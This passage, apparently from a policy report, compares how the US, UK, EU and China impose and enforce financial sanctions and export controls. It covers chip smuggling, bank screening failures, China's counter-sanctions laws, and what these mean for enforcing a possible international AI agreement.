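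This is a good reply to critics who rely on the number of names on the sanctions list. But it does not cover the 2022 freeze on about $280 billion of Russian state assets, which showed every government with reserves in the West that those reserves could be frozen. Nor does it cover secondary sanctions, which can affect any bank that deals with a listed party. The Treasury can also put companies at risk without naming them, as it did to foreign firms in five sectors of Iran's economy in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *A Tale of Two Sanctions Programs* (2026).

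Penalties under an AI agreement might be rare, but they would probably include threats against large companies and their banks. Such threats give a major power more reason to build its own payment system than sanctions on another smuggler do.

### The 2026 modernisation

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accepted part of the overuse argument at a conference on terrorist financing in Paris on 19 May 2026. He said that the best sanctions are "aggressive and targeted, with defined timelines", and that the effects of sanctions left in place for years without changing behaviour are nearly impossible to predict. He also promised to review obsolete designations so that banks could concentrate on sophisticated evasion. Lawder (2026) reported in *Bessent urges more disruption to Iran’s financing, will review US sanctions list* that the Treasury imposed new sanctions on Iran's tankers and front companies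 the same day.

The case for timelines is that officials must decide by a deadline whether a sanction has worked, instead of keeping it by default. The target also knows when the next decision is due, but it may simply wait for the deadline. The EU's experience suggests that this risk is manageable, since its members have renewed their Russia sanctions at every six-month deadline.

The Treasury has mostly removed old names so far. The first removals came on 28 May (OFAC, 2026), and more rounds followed in the summer and autumn.

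| Date in 2026 | Names removed | Who or what they were |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 76 | Dead people, scrapped ships, members of defunct networks, and people listed over ten years ago whom banks could not reliably identify |
| 27 July | 84 | 36 dead people and associated listings, 33 Iraqi entities, 7 old Colombian drug listings and 8 disrupted drug traffickers |
| 7 December | 63 | Dead people, defunct companies and ships no longer in use |

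The 33 Iraqi entities had been on the list since 1991 or 1992. They stayed there for 23 years after Saddam Hussein's government fell, which is strong evidence that sanctions persist by default.

In July OFAC also added identifying details to 22 entries and cleared up 18 sets of duplicates, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*. Small changes like these can save banks a lot of work. Suppose an old entry gives only a name that one person in 50,000 shares. A bank with 10 million customers will find about 200 possible matches and may be unable to rule any out. If OFAC adds a full date of birth, probably none of those 200 will share it by chance.

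The three rounds in the table removed 223 names, or little more than 1 percent of the list. The Treasury says it has removed over 1,100 listings since January 2025, but Newsroom America's *Treasury Removes 63 Names From Sanctions List in Fourth Modernization Round* (2026) reports that this total includes removals through ordinary petitions and the ending of whole programmes, with 518 from the Syria programme alone. OFAC has listed more than 1,700 Iranian targets since February 2025, some under Operation Economic Outcast, so new listings against Iran alone have outnumbered all the removals.

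The overall pace of new listings has slowed, however. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries*, they rose from 880 in 2017 to over 3,000 in 2024, then fell to about 1,300 in 2025. The Treasury is also reviewing programmes that have not produced "measurable outcomes". The review could do more to answer the overuse argument than removing dead people from the sanctions list, but only if officials first decide what each programme should achieve.

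The government has ended some programmes. According to OFAC's *Expiration of Emergency With Respect to the Situation in Ethiopia* (2026), President Biden declared an emergency over Ethiopia in September 2021, the Trump administration let it expire five years later, and OFAC then removed the remaining names. But the May and July announcements set no expiry dates for other sanctions.

Cuba is the clearest test of Bessent's standard that sanctions should end when they fail to change behaviour. Lew called the embargo ineffective after five decades and noted that Canada and the EU had passed laws forbidding their companies to comply with it. Yet Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that the United States sanctioned more Cuban targets in September 2026, including a state company serving the nickel industry and a grandson of former president Raúl Castro.

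Removing obsolete names, such as those of dead traffickers, makes the list easier to use and reverses some of the build-up that critics complain about. But it gives other governments no reason to feel safer relying on dollars, because they worry about what the United States might do next. In a speech on 23 June 2026, summarised by the law firm HSF Kramer, Bessent said that countries should not be allowed to use the dollar system while serving as conduits for sanctions evasion. Lew had warned that the more the United States attached such conditions to using the dollar, the more likely other countries were to move to other currencies.

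## Treasury sanctions and Commerce export controls in technology cases

If the Treasury put a large technology company on the SDN list, the company's customers and banks in many countries would have to stop dealing with it, which would give other governments more reason to worry about relying on the dollar. When the United States wants to keep advanced technology from a foreign company, it usually uses export controls instead. The Commerce Department administers most of these controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

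### What each list stops

If OFAC puts a Chinese electronics company on the SDN list, a New York bank holding the company's dollars must freeze them, and Americans must stop trading with it. If BIS instead puts the company on the Entity List, American suppliers need a licence to send it chips or anything else that US export rules cover, but it can still sell phones in the United States and use its New York bank account. BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) confirms that being on a Commerce list does not in itself prevent a company from receiving banking services.

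Export controls also reach some trade that sanctions miss, because they apply to the goods themselves. They cover American goods anywhere in the world, and some foreign goods that contain American parts or were made with American tools. A Malaysian dealer who resells an American chip to a listed Chinese company can therefore break US law without using dollars or dealing with an American.

OFAC keeps a third list, of companies it links to China's military or surveillance industries, which restricts only investment.

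| | SDN list | Entity List | Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | OFAC | BIS | OFAC |
| What it stops | Nearly all dealings with Americans, who must also freeze the target's property | Supplies of goods, software and technology under US export rules, unless BIS grants a licence | American trading in the company's publicly traded securities |
| May a US bank serve the company? | No | Usually | Yes, apart from the banned trades |
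| Companies it owns | Blocked at 50 percent | Not covered automatically while a 2025 rule is suspended | Not covered unless listed |

### Who decides, and on what evidence

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the Entity List. To add a company, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

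This test lets the committee list a company for what it might do, whereas OFAC needs evidence that meets the criteria in a particular executive order or statute. A civilian AI laboratory in China that buys smuggled chips could meet the committee's test without meeting any criterion in the terrorism or Russia orders. An Iranian oil trader may be on the SDN list but not the Entity List, because it does not buy sensitive technology.

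Companies on the Entity List also have less protection in court than those sanctioned by OFAC. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law Deripaska used to challenge OFAC. A company can ask the committee to reconsider, but in court it is largely limited to arguing that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers.

The government often uses sanctions and export-control lists in the same campaign. On 30 October 2024 the State Department and the Treasury sanctioned more than 350 people and companies over Russia's war, and Commerce added 40 to the Entity List. Sanctions were by then the much larger programme. GAO reports over 6,000 Russia-related designations by January 2025, compared with just over 900 foreign entities that Commerce had listed for supporting Russia's military.

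### ZTE

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, illegally shipped American technology to Iran and lied to investigators about it. In March 2017 it agreed to pay $892 million to Commerce, the Justice Department and OFAC. Commerce also imposed a seven-year ban on supplying ZTE with American technology, but suspended it as long as the company kept its promises.

In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had falsely claimed to have disciplined the employees involved, when it had paid them full bonuses. BIS then activated the ban. This "denial order" was stricter than an Entity List entry, which leaves suppliers free to apply for licences. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within four weeks it announced that it had stopped its main operations.

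President Trump was negotiating trade with China at the time. He said publicly that too many Chinese jobs were at risk and told Commerce to help ZTE get back into business. In June the company agreed to pay another $1 billion, place $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by BIS. The ban ended in July.

The Commerce Department nearly closed ZTE in a month by cutting off its supplies, without freezing its bank accounts. Few financial sanctions have worked as fast. But ZTE's rescue also showed other companies that a President might trade away a penalty once it began to hurt its target.

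### Huawei and the limits on investment

Huawei, ZTE's larger competitor, was harder to stop. BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019, citing an American indictment that accused it of misleading banks about its business in Iran. Huawei denied the charges. It had stockpiled components, and foreign factories could still make chips to its designs. In 2020 BIS began requiring licences to supply Huawei with chips made abroad using American tools. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold Honor, a phone brand. By 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced chip made in China.

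The licences also left large gaps in the export controls. Between November 2020 and April 2021, Commerce approved licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, according to figures released by a House committee. Actual sales were lower, since a licence only sets a maximum.

According to press reports in late 2019, American officials had considered putting Huawei on the SDN list but shelved the idea. Phone companies in Europe, Africa and Asia used its equipment, and many would have had to choose between paying Huawei and keeping their access to dollars.

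In 2021 the government instead put Huawei on the list that restricts investment. This made little difference to Huawei, which has no publicly traded shares. The ban matters more to SMIC, a publicly traded Chinese chipmaker that is also on the Entity List, but other investors can buy the shares that Americans give up.

Treasury rules that took effect on 2 January 2025 require Americans to notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and forbid the most sensitive ones. The rules cover investments made outside stock exchanges, such as buying part of a start-up. For AI, the rules as first issued banned investment in a company developing a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and required notice above 10²³. Military and surveillance uses could trigger the ban regardless of how much computing was used to train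 the model.

An American fund therefore has to ask a Chinese start-up how much computing power it used to train its model. The rule is one of the few in finance already tied to the size of an AI training run. But the fund may be unable to check the answer, and a developer that can raise money in China may not need American investors.

### Bank reports on technology purchases

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Treasury and Commerce Departments began asking banks to help enforce export controls. On 28 June, Treasury's FinCEN and Commerce's BIS issued a joint alert describing signs that a purchase might violate the controls. They asked banks to include a code in any suspicious activity report on the subject so that BIS investigators could find it. The two agencies issued a second alert in May 2023.

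FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* counts 333 reports that mentioned the alerts by 12 July 2023, covering almost $1 billion in suspicious activity. That sum includes attempted payments and may count some activity twice, because banks file follow-up reports. These reports are a tiny fraction of the more than four million suspicious activity reports that firms file each year, but they concerned a specific problem that an agency was already investigating.

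One report described an American maker of fluid-transfer components that had received payments from Russia until October 2022 and then began receiving them from a company in Central Asia. The bank could see that the customer had changed, but not whether the goods still ended up in Russia. In most of the reports, the payment details did not identify the exact product.

FinCEN credits the reports with helping BIS open investigations, seize goods and add companies to the Entity List, but it does not count the cases. After the United States and Russia, the most common addresses in the reports were in China and Hong Kong.

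The United States, the EU, Japan and Britain also drew up a Common High Priority List of 50 product categories that Russia wants for its weapons, such as certain electronics. The list gives exporters and banks a manageable number of goods to watch. According to GAO, world exports of these goods to Russia changed as follows, in 2024 dollars.

| Year | Exports to Russia |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $12.2 billion |
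| 2022 | $7.3 billion |
| 2023 | $8.2 billion |

Exports were still about a third lower in 2023 than before the invasion, and sales of the most sensitive categories were still falling. Russia was also paying more than twice as much for microelectronics as before. Most of this was probably because exporters in the United States and allied countries stopped selling directly, rather than because of 333 bank reports. China has supplied nearly 80 percent of the priority goods since the invasion. The State Department estimates that by January 2024 Chinese intermediaries had sold Russia more than $2.3 billion of such goods made by American and allied companies.

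### The threat to foreign banks

Reports from American banks could do little about a Chinese dealer paid through a Turkish bank, so in December 2023 President Biden threatened foreign banks directly. Executive Order 14114, *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to the Russian Federation's Harmful Activities* (2023), applies to banks that handle significant transactions for companies already sanctioned for working in Russian technology, defence, construction, aerospace or manufacturing. It also applies to banks that provide services involving Russia's military-industrial base, including payments for goods that the Treasury specifies after consulting the State and Commerce departments.

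The Treasury can, without warning, restrict or close such a bank's correspondent accounts in the United States or block its American assets. The order does not require proof that the bank knew what it was paying for. In June 2024 OFAC widened its definition of the military-industrial base to include everyone blocked under the main Russia order, among them Sberbank and VTB. A foreign bank could then risk sanctions even for handling payments for ordinary goods if they went through one of those banks.

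The threat seems to have worked quickly. Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo said the department's data showed less money moving between Russia and countries such as Turkey, the Emirates and Kazakhstan, according to Psaledakis, Lawder and Shalal in *Treasury says US warning to banks slows Russia financial flows*. Turkish statistics also show a drop in trade, with exports to Russia falling by 28.3 percent to $4.16 billion in the first half of 2024, according to Charter 97's *Turkey Blocks Exports To Russia*.

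These figures, however, cover Turkey's total exports, most of which had nothing to do with weapons. The banks probably refused much lawful trade, as they had with Iran. Some trade in forbidden goods may also have continued through smaller banks or other countries.

### When a bank "knows"

In October 2024 BIS clarified what it expected of banks. Its rules forbid anyone, including a foreign bank, from financing goods subject to US export controls while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, so a bank cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. OFAC is still stricter, because it can penalise an American bank for an innocent mistake.

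Suppose a distributor in Hong Kong sends $80,000 through a New York bank to an electronics dealer in Malaysia. The payment message does not identify the purchase. BIS generally does not expect the bank to investigate such payments before sending them. For payments likely to involve exports, it recommends immediate checks only against a limited list of high-risk names, such as military intelligence organisations and companies under denial orders.

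A month later the bank's staff notice that the distributor shares an address with a company on the Entity List. The distributor refuses to say who its customers are, so the bank files a suspicious activity report. BIS may then tell the bank that the distributor has been sending chips to Russia. Once the bank knows this, it is illegal for it to process further payments for such goods, and BIS expects it to stop them, if necessary by closing the account.

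BIS can stop a distributor's payments through one bank without publishing a listing or showing its evidence to a court. But the distributor may never learn why it lost its account, and it can open another at a bank BIS has not contacted. The guidance also gives banks another reason to drop small electronics dealers altogether.

### Commerce's ownership rule

Entity List restrictions traditionally applied only to the companies named on the list. If a listed Chinese company owned a trading firm in Singapore, an American exporter could sell to that firm unless the exporter knew the goods would go to the parent. On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, much as OFAC has done with blocked companies since 2008.

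The rule had been in force for about six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce. China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

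The United States got something in return, and American exporters were spared the considerable work of tracing who owned their customers. But BIS had judged that listed companies were using subsidiaries to evade the controls, and the suspension left them able to do so. Chinese companies can reasonably expect further extensions of the suspension while the talks continue. If AI enforcement depended on a similar rule, a country could try to negotiate its removal in a dispute over tariffs or minerals.

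### Smuggled Nvidia chips

The most advanced AI chips come mainly from Nvidia, an American company, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Smugglers buy them through companies outside China and disguise the shipments. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. The shipping papers were false, but investigators used records of bank transfers to trace more than $50 million in payments to the company back to China.

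On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and about sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was working to strengthen its safeguards (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

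Senators also blamed the government. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked why it had let Nvidia put national security at risk, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

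The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. Developers who rent computing power this way do not have to smuggle chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

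Commerce normally writes its own export rules, but BIS (2026) announced this rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury's involvement may prove useful because a developer who rents chips probably has to pay every month, which gives banks more chances to notice than a smuggler's single payment for a shipment. Front companies could still make those payments, and the invoices might list only cloud services.

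### Two withdrawn AI models

The government has also applied export controls to AI models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said that to comply it would have to disable the models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

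A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response to concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Commerce lifted the export controls on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

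OFAC could not easily have imposed this ban on foreigners. Its main statute lets it block property in which a foreigner has an interest, and an American company's model would not usually qualify. Its investigations also take months, while Commerce acted with a single directive. However, Commerce's order also cut off Americans, although it was aimed at foreigners.

Commerce was able to withdraw the models because Anthropic was in the United States, controlled access to them and obeyed. It could not do the same if the developer were in China, or if people around the world had already downloaded copies. It would have to restrict the developer's access to chips, or ask the Treasury to threaten the developer's banks with sanctions.

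### Scattered records and temporary staff

In most of these cases, different organisations hold the relevant records. Suppose a Singapore company buys 500 AI chips and secretly sends them to China. The manufacturer or its distributor has the serial numbers, a bank has the payer's name, and customs officials have a form that may describe the chips as something else. FinCEN may have a suspicious activity report. Each record can look innocuous until someone compares it with the others.

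The law does not require manufacturers to know who owns their products after the first sale, according to specialists whom GAO interviewed. If a factory in Asia makes an American company's chips and ships them straight to another country, the chips do not appear in US customs data. Small chips are also easy to hide. When the government lists one dealer, another takes its place, as happened with the Cali cartel's companies.

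The Justice and Commerce departments set up a joint strike force in February 2023 to bring such evidence together. By December 2024 it had brought public charges in 26 cases connected to Russia, China and Iran. That is a respectable number because criminal cases are slow to build, but it is small compared with the hundreds of companies Commerce had listed over Russia alone.

BIS also has few people for the work. Its regular budget was about $191 million in fiscal 2024, less than TFI's, and it has to process export licences as well as investigate violations. After the 2022 invasion it spent $22.1 million of emergency money, partly on 57 temporary employees, but added only two officers to check on American exports abroad. By the end of September 2024 that money had expired or been committed, more than two years before the Senate hearing on smuggled Nvidia chips.

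## Enforcement capacity in the UK, the EU and China

The United States let ZTE recover and suspended Commerce's ownership rule during trade talks with China. Other countries in an AI agreement might therefore want to be able to punish violators without American help. Britain and the EU have large financial centres and have sanctioned thousands of people and companies since 2022. China has adopted laws for resisting American sanctions and imposing its own.

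| | Britain | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses targets | Mostly the Foreign Office | All 27 governments, unanimously | Ministries, mainly commerce and foreign affairs |
| Who enforces | Mainly a finance ministry office with about 150 staff | National authorities | Ministries, and courts that hear private lawsuits |
| Who must obey | British persons anywhere, and anyone acting in Britain | EU persons anywhere, and anyone doing business in the EU | Anyone operating in China |
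| Main leverage | London's banks, currency trading and ship insurance | A large market, and foreign reserves held in Europe | Rare earths and other goods |

### Britain's sanctions office

HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, set up the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) in March 2016. OFSI had 27 staff in its first year and 40 in 2020–21, according to a government answer on the website Parallel Parliament. Its work multiplied after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in late 2024 its director, Giles Thomson, told a UK parliamentary committee that it had grown to around 150 staff. OFAC had 204 employees before the war, but it has to investigate its own targets. In Britain the Foreign Office chooses most targets, so OFSI can concentrate on licences, guidance and breaches.

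OFSI originally had to show that a firm knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking sanctions. Since 15 June 2022 it has been able to fine firms without proving either. A criminal conviction can bring up to seven years in prison, according to OFSI's *What are UK financial sanctions?*

British and EU ownership rules are also broader than OFAC's. They cover a company if a listed person owns more than half of it (half or more in the EU) or controls it in some other way. If a listed Russian owns 10 percent of a firm and chooses its directors, OFAC's 50 percent rule does not block the firm, but a bank in London or Paris would probably have to freeze the firm's account.

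The control test makes evasion harder, because selling a few shares is no longer enough. But banks can struggle to apply it, because control can rest on an unwritten private understanding. In 2023 a judge in the English Court of Appeal remarked that, under this test, Vladimir Putin might control every company in Russia.

British investigators, unlike their American counterparts, can consult a public register in which most companies must name the people who control them. Banks must also report frozen assets and suspected breaches to OFSI, and regulations of November 2024 extended such duties to letting agents, art dealers and insolvency practitioners.

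### Small fines and a large one for Citibank

The UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) recorded 394 suspected breaches in 2024–25, excluding terrorism cases. According to its annual review, it closed 214 cases that year, 76 of them without deciding whether anyone had broken the law, and imposed two fines totalling £480,000. OFSI says some cases are too minor to justify a long investigation. Firms reported more than half of the suspected breaches themselves. The review gives both 151 and 180 as the number that came from other sources, so OFSI's claim that it is finding more cases on its own is hard to check.

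The review also cites £37 billion in frozen assets as evidence of impact. That figure mainly measures how much Russian and Libyan money was under British jurisdiction, and is weak evidence of how well OFSI catches people who break the rules.

Gonzalo Saiz Erausquin of the London think tank RUSI counted 21 enforcement actions that OFSI had completed by October 2026. According to RUSI's *Sanctions are a National Priority but Where is the Data*, OFSI imposed no fine or one of £50,000 or less in 11 of them, and only three fines exceeded £1 million. OFSI imposed the largest, £20.47 million, on Standard Chartered in 2020 for lending to a Turkish bank then owned by Russia's Sberbank. OFAC's 2025 penalty against GVA Capital was roughly six times the three largest British fines combined.

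The other two large fines came in 2026. In May OFSI fined the British unit of Sabre, a travel technology company, just over £1 million for providing seven months of services to Ural Airlines, a sanctioned Russian airline. Sabre had tested other payment routes to get around the sanctions, according to the UK government's *UK issues largest penalty for financial sanctions breaches*.

In August OFSI fined the London branch of Citibank £4.73 million over 970 payments worth £19.7 million. According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), the bank's controls failed mostly between February and November 2022. OFSI's list included the Russian shipping company Sovcomflot, but Citibank's records listed it as "PAO Sovcomflot", using the Russian abbreviation for a public company, and the screening software did not match the two names. Partly for this reason, the bank processed 328 transactions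 for 29 companies that Sovcomflot owned or controlled.

In another group of cases the software did raise alerts, but staff had so many to check that some alerts waited for weeks. In May 2022 the bank told staff to request restrictions on an account under investigation only if they had evidence that a listed person owned at least half of the company. That threshold resembles OFAC's rule, and OFSI concluded that the change raised the risk of leaving accounts open.

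After a discount for disclosure and cooperation, the fine came to 24 percent of the value of the payments, about half the legal maximum. OFSI wants Parliament to double the maximum to £2 million or the full value of the breach, according to Mondaq's *OFSI updates financial sanctions enforcement framework*. For Citibank, that would have raised the maximum from £9.9 million to £19.7 million. *New and updated enforcement framework* (Thomson, 2026) describes other reforms that did not need legislation. They let firms settle cases, and they cut the maximum discount for disclosure and cooperation from 50 percent to 30 percent.

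OFSI also aims to decide 90 percent of investigations within 18 months and to complete half of its licensing cases within six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OFSI Sets Out Its Strategy for 2026-29* (2026). Even if it meets the licensing target, half of the applicants could wait longer than six months for permission to make a payment.

Trade sanctions are the weaker part of the British system. A separate office has enforced many of them since October 2024. It took no enforcement action in 2025–26, though it referred 40 older cases to the customs authority for possible prosecution. Only 6 percent of new cases came from its own intelligence work, according to RPC's *Trade Sanctions Developments*.

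The Citibank case shows that Britain can punish a large foreign bank for what it does in London. Britain can also put foreign banks on its own sanctions list. But few banks in Asia or the Gulf depend on sterling as much as on dollars, so the threat of losing British accounts rarely persuades them to stop dealing with a third party.

### European sanctions and national enforcement

EU sanctions need the agreement of every member government. In June 2022 Hungary used its veto to keep Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, off the sanctions list. Even so, the EU had adopted 21 packages of Russia sanctions by October 2026.

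In December 2025 the EU found a way around the veto for its most valuable measure, the immobilisation of the Russian central bank's assets. It used an emergency economic clause that requires only a qualified majority, which keeps the assets immobilised without a vote every six months. Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, holds most of the money, around €190 billion. The EU can therefore immobilise more of Russia's reserves than the United States, which holds only a small part of them.

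After the EU adopts a sanction, each member state enforces it with its own officials and penalties. RUSI reports that enforcement effort varies widely and that there is no central public record of investigations, fines or convictions. A company that wants to evade the rules can move its business to the country with the fewest investigators. German banks' lending similarly grew at affiliates in countries with weak institutions.

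A 2024 directive tried to narrow these differences by requiring governments to treat serious deliberate violations as crimes. For many offences involving €100,000 or more, the maximum prison sentence must be at least five years. For companies, the maximum fine must be at least 5 percent of worldwide turnover or €40 million. Governments had until 20 May 2025 to change their laws. Two months later the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened proceedings against 18 of them for failing to report that they had done so.

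These maximum penalties are high, and a 5 percent fine would be serious for any large bank. But the directive does not provide prosecutors or require a minimum number of cases. Without centrally collected data, it is hard to tell whether countries that changed their laws now prosecute more people.

Several politicians have proposed a central authority. In 2022 Mairead McGuinness, then the EU commissioner for financial services, raised the idea of a European version of OFAC. The French and German justice ministers suggested letting the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which handles fraud against the EU budget, take on sanctions cases. That would give the EU an office with its own investigators, but every government in the European Council would have to approve the change. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority in Frankfurt will have the narrower job of supervising how some large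 financial firms manage sanctions risks.

Europe also depends on Washington for some of its information. European police still ask the US Treasury to search SWIFT messages for signs of terrorist financing. The Commission studied a European system for such searches but concluded in 2013 that the case for building one was too weak.

The EU has traditionally objected to secondary sanctions, but it has begun to act against foreign banks that help Russia. In July 2025 it banned EU persons from dealing with two small Chinese banks near the Russian border. China responded the next month by banning dealings with two small Lithuanian banks. Both bans probably had little financial effect, because small local banks do little business so far from home. The United States would probably also have threatened other foreign banks that kept serving the two Chinese banks, but the EU did not.

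### Europe's attempt to keep trading with Iran

The US withdrawal from the Iran agreement in 2018 tested Europe's independence, because the EU wanted its companies to keep doing business with Iran. The EU revised its "blocking statute", a 1996 law passed mainly against the US embargo on Cuba. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with certain American sanctions and lets them sue for damages that those sanctions cause.

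Most large companies left Iran anyway. SWIFT disconnected several Iranian banks in November 2018, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. The same month, Telekom Deutschland, whose parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States, cancelled phone and internet contracts with Bank Melli's branch in Hamburg.

Bank Melli sued, and the European Court of Justice ruled in December 2021 that a company may end such a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests the company was obeying American sanctions, it must prove it had another motive. Judges must also weigh the harm the company would suffer if they made it continue the contract. The ruling gives an Iranian customer some chance in court but does not protect a European company from losing its American business.

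In January 2019, France, Germany and Britain created INSTEX, a payment company meant to match European sales to Iran with European purchases from Iran. If a French company sold €500,000 of medicine to a hospital in Tehran and a German company bought €500,000 of pistachios from an Iranian farm, the German buyer would pay the French seller, the hospital would pay the farm, and no money would cross the Iranian border.

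The method works only if the two flows are roughly equal. Europe had stopped buying Iranian oil, so there was little money on the European side to pay European exporters. Many companies would have feared American penalties even without a cross-border payment. INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten European governments, decided in early 2023 to close it.

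### China's laws against foreign sanctions

China has long condemned sanctions that the UN has not approved, but until 2020 it had few laws for punishing companies that obeyed them. That year the Ministry of Commerce created the Unreliable Entity List for foreigners who cut off Chinese companies without a commercial reason or harm China's interests. The ministry can ban those listed from trading with China or investing there.

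China's commerce ministry did not add any companies to its unreliable entity list until February 2023, when it listed Lockheed Martin and a unit of Raytheon over arms sales to Taiwan. Neither sold much to China. In 2025 it listed companies with more to lose, including the clothing company PVH, which it accused of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang, and the American biotechnology company Illumina. It barred Illumina from exporting gene sequencers to China, but the company earned less than a tenth of its revenue there.

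China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 lets officials freeze the property of people who help carry out foreign sanctions, refuse them visas and forbid dealings with them. Regulations of March 2025 spelled out the kinds of property officials may freeze, such as bank deposits, shares and intellectual property. The law also lets Chinese companies sue anyone who harms them by applying foreign sanctions.

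One of these lawsuits concerns a payment similar to the blocked Turkish one described at the start. In July 2023 Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, sent about $40 million through two American banks to a company in Hong Kong, but the money never arrived. OFAC later listed the Hong Kong company as a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the banks said they had frozen the money or released it to OFAC.

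Haiyue is not under sanctions itself. In early 2026 it sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries for the $40 million plus interest, and courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). If Haiyue wins, American banks will have to consider that complying with OFAC can make them liable for the same sum in China.

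### The blocking order of May 2026

China's 2021 blocking rules work much like the European statute, but the government did not use them for more than five years. On 2 May 2026 the Ministry of Commerce issued the first order under them, which forbids anyone in China to apply American sanctions to five private oil refineries that OFAC had listed for buying Iranian oil. The order covers the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies and foreigners living in China, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

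A foreign bank's Shanghai subsidiary may therefore break Chinese law if it freezes a refinery's account, and expose its parent to American penalties if it does not. Squire Patton Boggs' *China issues its first blocking order* suggests asking the Chinese ministry for an exemption or OFAC for a licence. The ministry may grant an exemption where obeying the order would cause exceptional hardship, according to Fortune (2026). It can thus let a large state bank protect its dollar accounts while appearing firm in public.

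The order probably changed little for the refineries, because private refiners already depended less on American finance than the state companies did. Its diplomatic effect may have been larger. After visiting China in May, President Trump said he was considering lifting the sanctions on the five refineries, though the wider trade talks could explain this just as well.

Two further regulations of April 2026 go beyond sanctions. One lets officials carry out unannounced inspections and blacklist people who promote improper foreign measures. On 15 May, two ministries used that regulation to forbid anyone in China from helping an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. The EU had reportedly demanded extensive records from Chinese banks.

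The other regulation lets officials punish people who break Chinese law by collecting information on Chinese supply chains. Both regulations could affect investigators trying to trace AI chips or payments inside China, even if their own government had not yet sanctioned anyone.

### Rare earths, chips and batteries

China has been most successful when it has withheld goods. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker, over sales to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to ration customers to one battery per drone.

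Rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, matter to far more companies. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Within weeks Ford had to stop work at a Chicago factory because it lacked parts. In June the United States agreed to relax some of its own export restrictions in return for faster Chinese licences.

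In October 2025 China announced a much wider rule, modelled on American export controls. Some products made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. At the end of the month China agreed to suspend the rule for a year, as part of the truce that also paused the US Commerce Department's ownership rule.

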